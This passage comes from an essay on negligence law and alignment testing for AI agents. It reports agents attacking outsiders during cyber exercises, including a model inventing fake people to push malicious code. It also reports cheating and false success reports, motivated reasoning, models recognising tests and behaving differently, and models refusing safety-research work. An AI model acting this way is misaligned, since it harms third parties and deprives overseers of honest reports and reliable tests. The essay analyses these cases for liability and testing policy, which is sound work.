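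Ball argues that experts can update private standards faster than legislatures can amend statutes, and can set them before an accident, whereas a jury decides years afterwards. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do. That would be an improvement for alignment testing, where a company now has to guess what a jury will think of methods that researchers still dispute.

Critics object that certifiers would depend on developers for business and might compete by loosening their standards. The threat of losing a licence would help only if officials could identify lax certifiers, which is hard when the worst accidents are rare. Victims would also give up their claims and get nothing in return. Kierans and colleagues describe a different bargain in American nuclear law, which caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available but ensures that victims are paid quickly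 up to that amount. They think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous standards, though they acknowledge that capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

Ball's protection also doesn't cover misalignment, because it applies to misuse by customers. If an agent deletes a stranger's files without being asked, the customer hasn't misused it, so the stranger could still sue. Extending the protection to misalignment would be harder to justify, because the developer, not the victim, controls the training and the tests. It would be safer to treat a certificate as evidence of care, which a plaintiff could rebut by showing that the developer knew of a fault or that the certified tests were out of date.

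Developers may soon have to accept outside checks without getting protection from lawsuits in return. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If hiring them becomes normal practice, governments will have less reason to offer that protection in exchange.

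## What an adequate testing programme would contain

No American statute yet lists the alignment tests a developer must run, so a jury would have to judge a testing programme part by part. The grades below apply to a large developer about to release an agent in December 2026. "Required now" means a developer with no good reason for leaving the part out would probably lose on breach. "Arguable" means reasonable jurors could disagree. "Beyond" means a judge should reject a claim that rests on that omission alone. The grades are predictions because there is so little case law, and they are based on what each part costs and what testers found with it in 2025 and 2026.

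| Part of the programme | Main cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Secure test environments | Engineering work, some loss of realism | Required now |
| Scenario tests of harmful tendencies | Days of staff time for each scenario | Required now for kinds of accident already seen |
| Automated audits | Computing time, staff to read flagged runs | Required now, though their breadth is arguable |
| Checks for cheating and false reports | Small additions to existing tests | Required now |
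| Examination of internal activity | Specialists and access to the weights | Beyond, but arguable for a company that already has the tools |
| Tests before internal deployment | A day or more of delay to research | A short check is required now, a long one is arguable |
| Outside evaluators | Weeks of access, confidentiality | Arguable |
| Retesting after changes | Rerunning existing tests | Required now for new weights or new permissions, otherwise arguable |
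| Written rule linking results to release | Some loss of flexibility | Arguable |

### Secure test environments

Testing can itself hurt outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident with another company's model. It was measuring how well seven models could attack two simulated networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access open so that agents could download tools. It also switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in the public versions, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

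Agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

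The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25. A general security alarm picked up unusual traffic on July 28, and the team stopped every run within an hour, but it had no monitor for watching the agents as they worked. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but in others the agent went after outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought that instruction necessary.

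UK AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations. A defendant could offer that as evidence of custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court might still find the practice negligent, because an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care. AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the precaution was available and evidently affordable.

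AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, whereas in Anthropic's own accidents a set-up error had left it open, although the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, one more than the company had first disclosed, all in exercises built by an outside partner. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

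An adequate environment would block internet access by default and open only the connections the task needs. A live monitor would be able to stop the agent, and somebody would check beforehand that the task has a permitted solution. UK AISI said in August that it was introducing all these safeguards. Its later post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), sets the right goal, an environment that prevents harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

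A drawback of isolation is that the model may detect that its environment is artificial. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in fully simulated exercises, the model's output in 89% of runs stated that its tool results were fabricated. A developer might therefore reasonably allow some real connections, provided that it limits and monitors them. That would not justify giving unrestricted internet access to an agent that is practising attacks without its usual filters.

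The case for requiring secure test environments is stronger than for any other part of the programme. Since July no developer can say that the danger is unforeseeable, and the people at risk are strangers who never agreed to take part. A developer that lends an unfiltered model to an outside tester should also ask how the tester will contain it. Anthropic now sets requirements for such partners. An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needs "stronger, shared standards" for test environments, but a jury can find that an environment was carelessly secured before those standards exist.

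### Scenario tests and automated audits

In a scenario test, such as the disk-space test, staff build a situation in which a harmful shortcut is available and run the model through it many times. The main advantage over watching ordinary use is that staff can repeatedly observe how the model behaves in a situation that would otherwise be rare.

If an agent goes wrong in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

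1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The photographer's agent deleted somebody's files in one job out of 50,000, so watching 300 ordinary jobs would have given the company a 0.6% chance of seeing this happen. Suppose the disk fills up in one job out of 5,000, and the agent then deletes other people's files one time in ten. If testers fill the disk every time, 22 runs are enough to give them the 90% chance of catching the fault that the earlier calculation assumed.

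Automated audits reduce the work people must do to devise test scenarios by using one model to test another. The auditor model receives a short description of a situation, plays the user and the surrounding computer system, and adapts to whatever the tested model does. Another model then reads the transcript and classifies the behaviour. Petri and Bloom are open-source tools for this. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a set of scenarios built partly with both tools. People reviewed every machine-written scenario for realism before including it.

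Even a test that finds nothing alarming is useful to a careful developer, which can use the result to show a jury that it looked for the fault. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to engage with the work.

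The cost is modest for a large company. If a run costs $50 in computing time, running each of 100 scenarios three times costs $15,000. The runs can be done in parallel, so even a scenario that takes an agent a day and a half need not delay a release by much more than that. The larger expense is the time staff spend reading what the automated judge has flagged.

A developer that releases an agent without any such tests would therefore probably be in breach. It could much more easily defend a testing programme that missed some scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Before July 2026, a jury could have forgiven a developer for not thinking of that combination. It has since appeared in published accounts of real accidents, and Anthropic has added a version to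 its pre-release tests. A developer that trains agents to find software flaws could hardly justify leaving it out now.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

Scenario tests can also help establish why something went wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long job periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to generate the outside world's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm anyone.

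With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside its task. But when it resumed the job, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said the attack would hurt real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

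Asking a model whether it would do something harmful is quick and inexpensive, but a developer with no other evidence has hardly tested what its agent tends to do. Mythos 5 could have given good answers to such questions and still attacked the maintainer.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often gave bad reasons to believe the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Every bad reason they counted supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this likely motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had favoured models that find ways to finish their tasks, but could not confirm this without access to the training data.

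The researchers next built 100 simulated exercises to test whether other models would do the same. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
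| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low figures may understate the risk. Opus 4.8 ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles and seldom because it judged the attack wrong, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still show no failures in 300 independent runs about 5% of the time.

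Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic has some evidence that better training was the cause, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but AISI is not confident that this accounts for the difference. A developer defending one of the newer models should therefore not present the low figure as proof that it had fixed the fault.

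### Whether staged scenarios predict real behaviour

A developer that skipped a scenario test may argue that staged scenarios reveal little about real use, and there is respectable support for this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the same model can behave quite differently depending on the system built around it, such as whether that system makes it ask for clarification or confirm a plan before acting. Testing the bare model may therefore give the wrong result for the product. Scenarios can also be far-fetched. Raters of 100 scenarios from *Pressure Reveals Character* tended to find the edge cases less plausible, although the paper describes those cases as essential.

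The measured rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. In Anthropic's replica of its own accident with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 80%. The two tests count somewhat different conduct, so neither figure is wrong, but nobody could use either to estimate how often the model will attack third parties next year.

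Broad assessments can miss a serious fault. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. On June 25 it corrected the card's summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the fuller discussion in the card. A month later the model invented people to deceive a stranger. Anthropic accepts that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

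AISI's researchers reply that evaluators should still treat bad behaviour in a staged scenario as important evidence, even when the model says the scenario is simulated. Mythos 5 also said that a real maintainer was simulated, so such a remark does not show that the model would behave better in the real world. They also cite an OpenAI finding that models stated they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, while doing real work. Both sets of simulations also matched the real incidents in one important respect, which is that Mythos 5 came out worst.

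In negligence, a simulated test seems to be stronger evidence when it finds a fault than when it finds nothing. A developer that has watched its agent deceive people in simulation knows that the agent can behave this way and has reason to investigate. It would be reckless to assume that the agent will deceive only simulated people. A good result offers limited protection, because real use may differ from the simulation in ways that matter. The developer can reduce that gap by testing the agent with the tools, instructions and permissions that customers will actually get.

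The dispute is also of limited help to a developer that ran no tests, because even a test that misses half of all faults can be worth its cost under the formula set out earlier.

### Checks for cheating and false reports

Some of the most useful checks look for an ordinary failing, where the agent cuts a corner and then says it did the work. Testers can compare the agent's final message with the log of what it did. They can also set a task that nobody could complete honestly and record whether the agent stops and explains the problem, breaks a rule to finish, or falsely reports success. The disk-space test is an example, because the proper response to a full disk is to stop and ask.

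Such behaviour is common. In July 2026 UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Developers had already reported similar conduct to METR. Anthropic has since built several tasks that a model cannot complete without leaving the permitted area, and Mythos 5 was the most likely of the models it tested to leave it.

A developer that already tests its agent on coding work needs only to add some impossible tasks and compare the agent's reports with the logs. The potential harm from false reports is less dramatic than that from a cyberattack but far more frequent. If an agent falsely reports that it has backed up a company's records, the company may delete the originals. A developer would find it very hard to explain why it had not tested for a fault that its competitors had publicly described.

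Testing should cover the kinds of work the developer sells the model for. A good record in programming exercises is weak evidence that an agent will report honestly on a patient's medication chart.

### Examination of internal activity

Any serious test programme should include reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, although that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. The monitors that Anthropic tested, which read the reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument led them to treat everything as simulated.

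Interpretability tools instead examine the numerical activity inside the network. Anthropic used them on its own incidents and found weak signs that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The company also uses them in its audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a reviewer with access to the internal activity found that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

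The same problem makes negligence hard to establish. If specialists can detect that a model suspects it is being tested but cannot say what it would have done otherwise, a court can hardly hold a company negligent for not having that measurement. The work also requires staff whom most companies do not have, and access to the model's weights. A claim based only on the lack of such an examination should fail for now.

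A company that already has working testing tools but does not use them on its riskiest model cannot argue that the method is unavailable, and the extra cost of using them may be small. Whether a jury should blame the company would depend on evidence that the tools had caught similar faults before.

### Tests before internal deployment

Anthropic has introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it deploys agents more broadly inside the company, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its review process before internal deployment.

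One day is a small delay for a company whose agents are about to get access to source code, passwords and a network. A short check of this kind is therefore a reasonable minimum, and after the July accidents it would be difficult to defend having no check at all. The developer might begin with the tests most likely to reveal sabotage, deception or attempts to leave a restricted area, and postpone the tests that concern the public.

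A one-day review cannot catch every problem. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring the model's internal use. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the longest would not have finished within the review. The institute that described the process concludes that companies should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

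Whether care requires a longer test before internal use is debatable, because a longer test delays research and may still miss faults that take days to appear. If the developer keeps the test short, it should give the agent few permissions at first and monitor how the agent uses them. A company that gave an untried model full, unmonitored access after one day would have avoided the cost of both precautions.

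### Outside evaluators

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the first public exercise of its kind between leading developers, and they published the results that August. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, and that o3 behaved comparatively well. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

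The exchange showed that competitors can test each other's models without handing over the weights. But the models were already public, so the results came too late to affect the decisions to release them.

Independent bodies have since gone further. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attacks than the institute had seen from earlier OpenAI models. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts but wrote separate reports. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four earlier incidents, with access to confidential information from staff. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, have investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

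Outside testing before release is far from settled practice, though. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. Pausing tests that might harm third parties is a form of care, but it does not explain why a model should go without an outside check in an isolated environment.

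An outside evaluator is most valuable when it looks for different faults than the developer does, or has no reason to hope that the model passes. The AISI run is some evidence of this, because it revealed conduct that Anthropic's pre-release audits had not predicted. But Anthropic later found similar conduct in its own records, so a thorough internal team might have found it too. There are also few qualified evaluators, and a developer cannot compel a government institute to test its model.

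For these reasons, it is arguable whether failing to seek outside review is negligent. A plaintiff would have the strongest case against a developer whose staff disagreed about a worrying result and which then consulted nobody outside the company. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check how developers investigate risks, but he proposes this as regulation because he does not think lawsuits alone are enough. If most developers meet the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors, a court could reasonably expect more of a developer that does not.

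### Retesting after changes

Test results for one version of a model are a poor guide to how the next will behave. In AISI's simulated exercises, OpenAI's models attacked outsiders more often with each release. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked them far more often than Opus 4.8 had, but Mythos 5.1 hardly ever did. A developer that assumed a new model would behave as well as the last could have been badly wrong twice in one year.

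The company has already built the scenarios, so retesting takes little more than computing time and a few days of reading. Failing to retest after changing the weights, or what the agent is allowed to do, would be very hard to justify. Suppose the photographer's agent had passed its tests when it could only edit files in a single folder, and the company later let it manage whole servers. The old results would be almost no evidence of whether it would delete a stranger's pictures.

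A company may adjust a system prompt several times a week, and repeating every test after each minor change would be expensive and uncover little. It could instead run a small set of the most revealing scenarios after each change and the full set once a month. A developer should also test again after an accident at another company. After July 2026, a developer that already had an agent capable of hacking on the market had good reason to check it for the behaviour that other companies had just disclosed, even if it had not changed the agent.

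### A written rule linking results to release

It is plainly unreasonable for a developer to test a model and then release it before anyone with authority has looked at the results. It is less certain whether the developer must also write down in advance which results will stop a release.

A rule made beforehand protects the release decision from pressure to launch. Once a company has announced a date, its managers may find reasons to dismiss a bad score as a quirk of the test. The rule takes almost no effort to write and could also make a good decision easier to defend.

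Choosing the threshold is difficult. AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber filters for its test, so the 32% result does not describe the product that customers use. A rule that forbade release at 5% in such a test might block a model whose filters would have stopped nearly every attack, but ignoring the result would mean assuming that the filters never fail. Researchers have not agreed on a figure, and a court has no better way to choose one. A developer that made a reasoned decision without a fixed threshold could still have been careful.

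The argument for a rule is strongest where the fault is simple and the remedy imposes little burden. Before testing its coding agent, the company could have written that if the agent deleted another person's files in any of 30 runs, file deletion would stay disabled until a corrected version passed the same test. Engineers could have followed this rule without settling any scientific dispute, and the launch could have gone ahead on time.

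## Releasing a model whose faults testing cannot rule out

If the coding agent passes all 30 runs of the disk-space test, the company has followed its own rule but still does not know that the agent is safe. The agent may fail too rarely for 30 runs to show it, or it may have recognised the test and behaved better than it will with customers. The company must decide whether to release the agent anyway, and legal scholars disagree about how far negligence law governs that decision.

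### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The output of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included suspicions of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) have since measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, they collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models sort them. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

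OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Many of those mistakes involved users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

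A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested during the test, so the researchers also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process. They found it in 62% to 76% of alignment-test runs, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

Such reasoning can change what a model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which removing it could increase covert actions, so the model had seemed safer partly because it recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may instead misbehave more in a test because it believes nothing there is real. A developer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse.

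The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models' visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes.

A clean test result may prove little, as GPT-6 Astra shows. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Apollo Research tested Astra before release and, according to the news site Transformer, found so much evaluation awareness that it said low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. In UK AISI's exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs.

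Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The disclosure is commendable, but it would also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew the limits of tests that found no failures.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators must now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. A defeat device is software that makes a car run cleanly during an emissions test and pollute more on the road. A carmaker installs one deliberately, but training pressure alone may teach a model to conceal its behaviour. A developer that takes a good test result at face value may therefore be careless even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

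### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers try to correct for this by making tests resemble real work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) surveys several methods. Some researchers give the model the instructions and tools it would have in use, or run it inside the actual software. Others replay records of real work and add a test at the end. In one study of Gemini agents, more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. Artificial settings may therefore exaggerate some faults, but a test with fewer nudges is also less likely to provoke a rare fault.

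Williams and colleagues simulate a model's release by taking real conversations with an older model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting how often it misbehaves. On all three of their measures, evaluation awareness in these simulations was within 2.6 times its rate in real traffic. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

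Predictions from simulated testing can be badly wrong about the size of a risk. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and servers outside the conversation. The researchers had another model imitate those systems' responses, with access to past responses and a copy of the code. A third model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before these improvements, the rate was 11.6%.

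Telling a model that it is in real use is not enough to make it rule out a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models whose instructions described a real deployment still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even if the model cannot recognise the test, a clean record rules out only failures that are common enough to appear in it. By the earlier formula, an agent that fails in a share q of runs has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of n clean ones. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

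(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n when q is small

The table applies this to ordinary jobs, using the earlier figures of $50 a run and ten million jobs before anyone corrects the fault.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible in ten million jobs | Cost of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000,000 | $1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | $15,000 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | $7.5 million |
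| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | $1.5 billion |

The company would have to spend $7.5 million watching ordinary jobs to rule out a failure rate above the photographer's one in 50,000. That is far more than the $500,000 expected loss, so the Hand formula would not require this testing.

Scenario tests are much cheaper. If the disk fills up in one job out of 5,000, then 300 clean runs with a full disk put an upper bound on the overall rate of such deletions of 1% of one in 5,000, or one in 500,000. Establishing the same bound with ordinary runs would take 1.5 million of them and cost the company $75 million. But scenario tests work only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and this bound depends on a good estimate of how often disks fill up.

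Testing can miss rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

The bound also assumes that the model fails as often in use as in the test. An agent might recognise 99% of tests and behave perfectly in those, but fail 10% of the time when it thinks the work is real. It would fail an average of one test run in 1,000, so it would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs. If it did, the developer would calculate an upper bound of 1%, while customers would see a failure rate of about 10%. More runs would eventually expose the fault, unless the agent recognised every test.

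### Whether releasing the model can itself be negligent

A developer may have run every useful test and still be unable to rule out faults in its model. Weil thinks that having run those tests would often defeat a negligence claim, and that the law therefore needs strict liability.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects that a company that has done the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. This is because a plaintiff must prove a breach, which he thinks in practice means naming an established precaution that the developer left out.

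Weil argues that courts will not treat the release itself as the careless act. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have deployed a model that nobody fully understands.

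Weil's last premise is that some harmful behaviour cannot be prevented by any precaution now available. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he imagines a user telling an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks, and the victims may be unable to name any specific measure that would have stopped it. If all three premises hold, negligence law cannot impose liability in such a case.

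Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to fill this gap. It would make the developer liable when the agent does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* also supports strict liability, on the ground that developers admit they do not know what their systems can do.

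Ramakrishnan disputes the claim that courts will not examine the decision to release a model. He concedes that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier route to the grocery store. But he argues that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving and has no similar norm in favour of releasing an AI system that may behave dangerously. Releasing one despite a substantial remaining risk can naturally be called a lack of care. California's jury instruction No. 401 also does not distinguish the decision to carry on an activity from the care taken in doing so.

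He also reports finding no case in which an AI developer defended a claim about its model's misaligned behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The defendants have all said they took reasonable precautions. This is weak evidence of how a court would rule, because the cases are few and any defendant would rather claim to have been careful. But his explanation is plausible. A company that admits it could not control a dangerous model, and released it anyway, risks punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct.

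Weil thinks the responsible course may sometimes be to hold a model back until safety methods improve. The two scholars therefore agree that a release can be irresponsible, but disagree about whether a court would find such a release negligent.

### The diet drug and the cricket ball

The better of Ramakrishnan's two main precedents is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014). Catherine Lance took the appetite suppressant Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of a lung condition that her mother blamed on the drug. The federal regulator had approved Redux, and its packaging prominently warned of that condition. Lance's mother argued that Redux was so dangerous that Wyeth should never have sold it, and she did not criticise the warning.

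Wyeth replied that a drug company could be liable only for impurities or inadequate warnings. The court disagreed by four votes to two, holding that the duty of care can require a company to give a warning, strengthen it, or keep the product off the market. The mother did not have to prove that Wyeth could have designed a safer drug. Under this ruling, a plaintiff does not always have to identify a missing safety measure.

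But the court set a demanding standard. A company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Hardly any frontier model would meet that description, since even a dangerous one is useful to many people. The court also had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, because Wyeth had asked for judgment without a trial. The court acknowledged that the case would have been harder if Redux had still been approved and doctors were still prescribing it.

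Another difference helps AI plaintiffs. A patient who takes a drug gets its benefits as well as its risks, whereas the photographer got nothing from the agent that deleted her pictures. A product can be worth the risk to every customer and still put strangers in unreasonable danger. *Lance* does not settle how a court should weigh the benefits to customers against the danger to strangers.

Ramakrishnan's other main precedent is the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951). In August 1947 a batsman in Manchester hit a ball over a fence and injured Miss Stone, who was outside her house nearly 100 yards away. Lord Porter thought the evidence showed that about six balls had reached the road in 38 years. The court ruled for the cricket club because the risk was too small for a reasonable person to anticipate injury.

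The passage Ramakrishnan quotes comes from Lord Reid, who said that where a cricket match would always put outsiders at substantial risk, the game "should not be played there at all". Lord Reid did not need this point to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts. It is still a clear statement that the absence of a workable precaution does not excuse a substantial risk. The word "there" limits his objection to the particular ground, rather than extending it to cricket in general. A court could similarly hold that a developer should not have put a particular model in charge of hospital records, without objecting to frontier models in general.

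### A suspected fault and an unknown one

Suppose an agent manages companies' computer networks, and its predecessor attacked outsiders. The new agent passes every test, but the developer has evidence that it recognises nearly all of them as tests. Nobody can say whether it will do serious damage once in 1,000 jobs or once in ten million.

Ramakrishnan has the better argument. The developer knows about the danger and that its tests cannot measure it. A driver who sees a brake warning light cannot calculate the chance that the brakes will fail, but is still careless to join the motorway at full speed. A jury could similarly find it careless to give this agent to every customer at once with full permissions. If the release itself was the breach, the plaintiff also largely avoids the separate difficulty Weil raises, which is proving that more testing would have prevented her injury.

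Another agent might start changing patients' doses after reading a certain combination of harmless-looking notes, when nobody had seen anything like this in any model and no test available at the time could have found it. Weil's argument is much stronger here. The court in *Lance* warned that a drug's later withdrawal did not prove that Wyeth should have known of the danger earlier, because the information might have emerged only in ordinary use. The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects might also protect the developer.

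But even when no test could have found a fault, some other precaution might have prevented the harm. A pharmacist who had to approve every changed dose could have caught this one without knowing why the agent had changed it. Backups and limited permissions also protect against faults that nobody has diagnosed. Usually only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and wrong doses are a foreseeable kind of harm from an agent that can edit them.

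If the patient is injured even though the developer tested well and required a pharmacist's approval, she would probably recover nothing in negligence, unless releasing the agent with those precautions was still unreasonable. Ramakrishnan doubts that jurors would sympathise with a developer who called the harm unpredictable, but his examples, such as a model that steals or encourages a child to kill himself, involve kinds of behaviour that developers already know about. If the fault was truly unknown and the developer released the model carefully, Weil is right that only strict liability would reliably compensate her.

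Strict liability would compensate her, but it could also deter releases that benefit society overall. Suppose a careful release would earn the developer $50 million, bring other people $100 million in benefits, and cause strangers $80 million in expected harm. Society would gain $70 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million and so would not release the model. Under negligence law, it would release the model and the strangers would bear the $80 million. Weil replies that developers who expect large benefits will still have strong reasons to innovate. That is true when they can charge for most of those benefits, but in this example most of the benefits go to other people.

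Strict liability may also work badly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it has no reason to give up profit for the less destructive option. Under negligence law, choosing that option might save it from liability.

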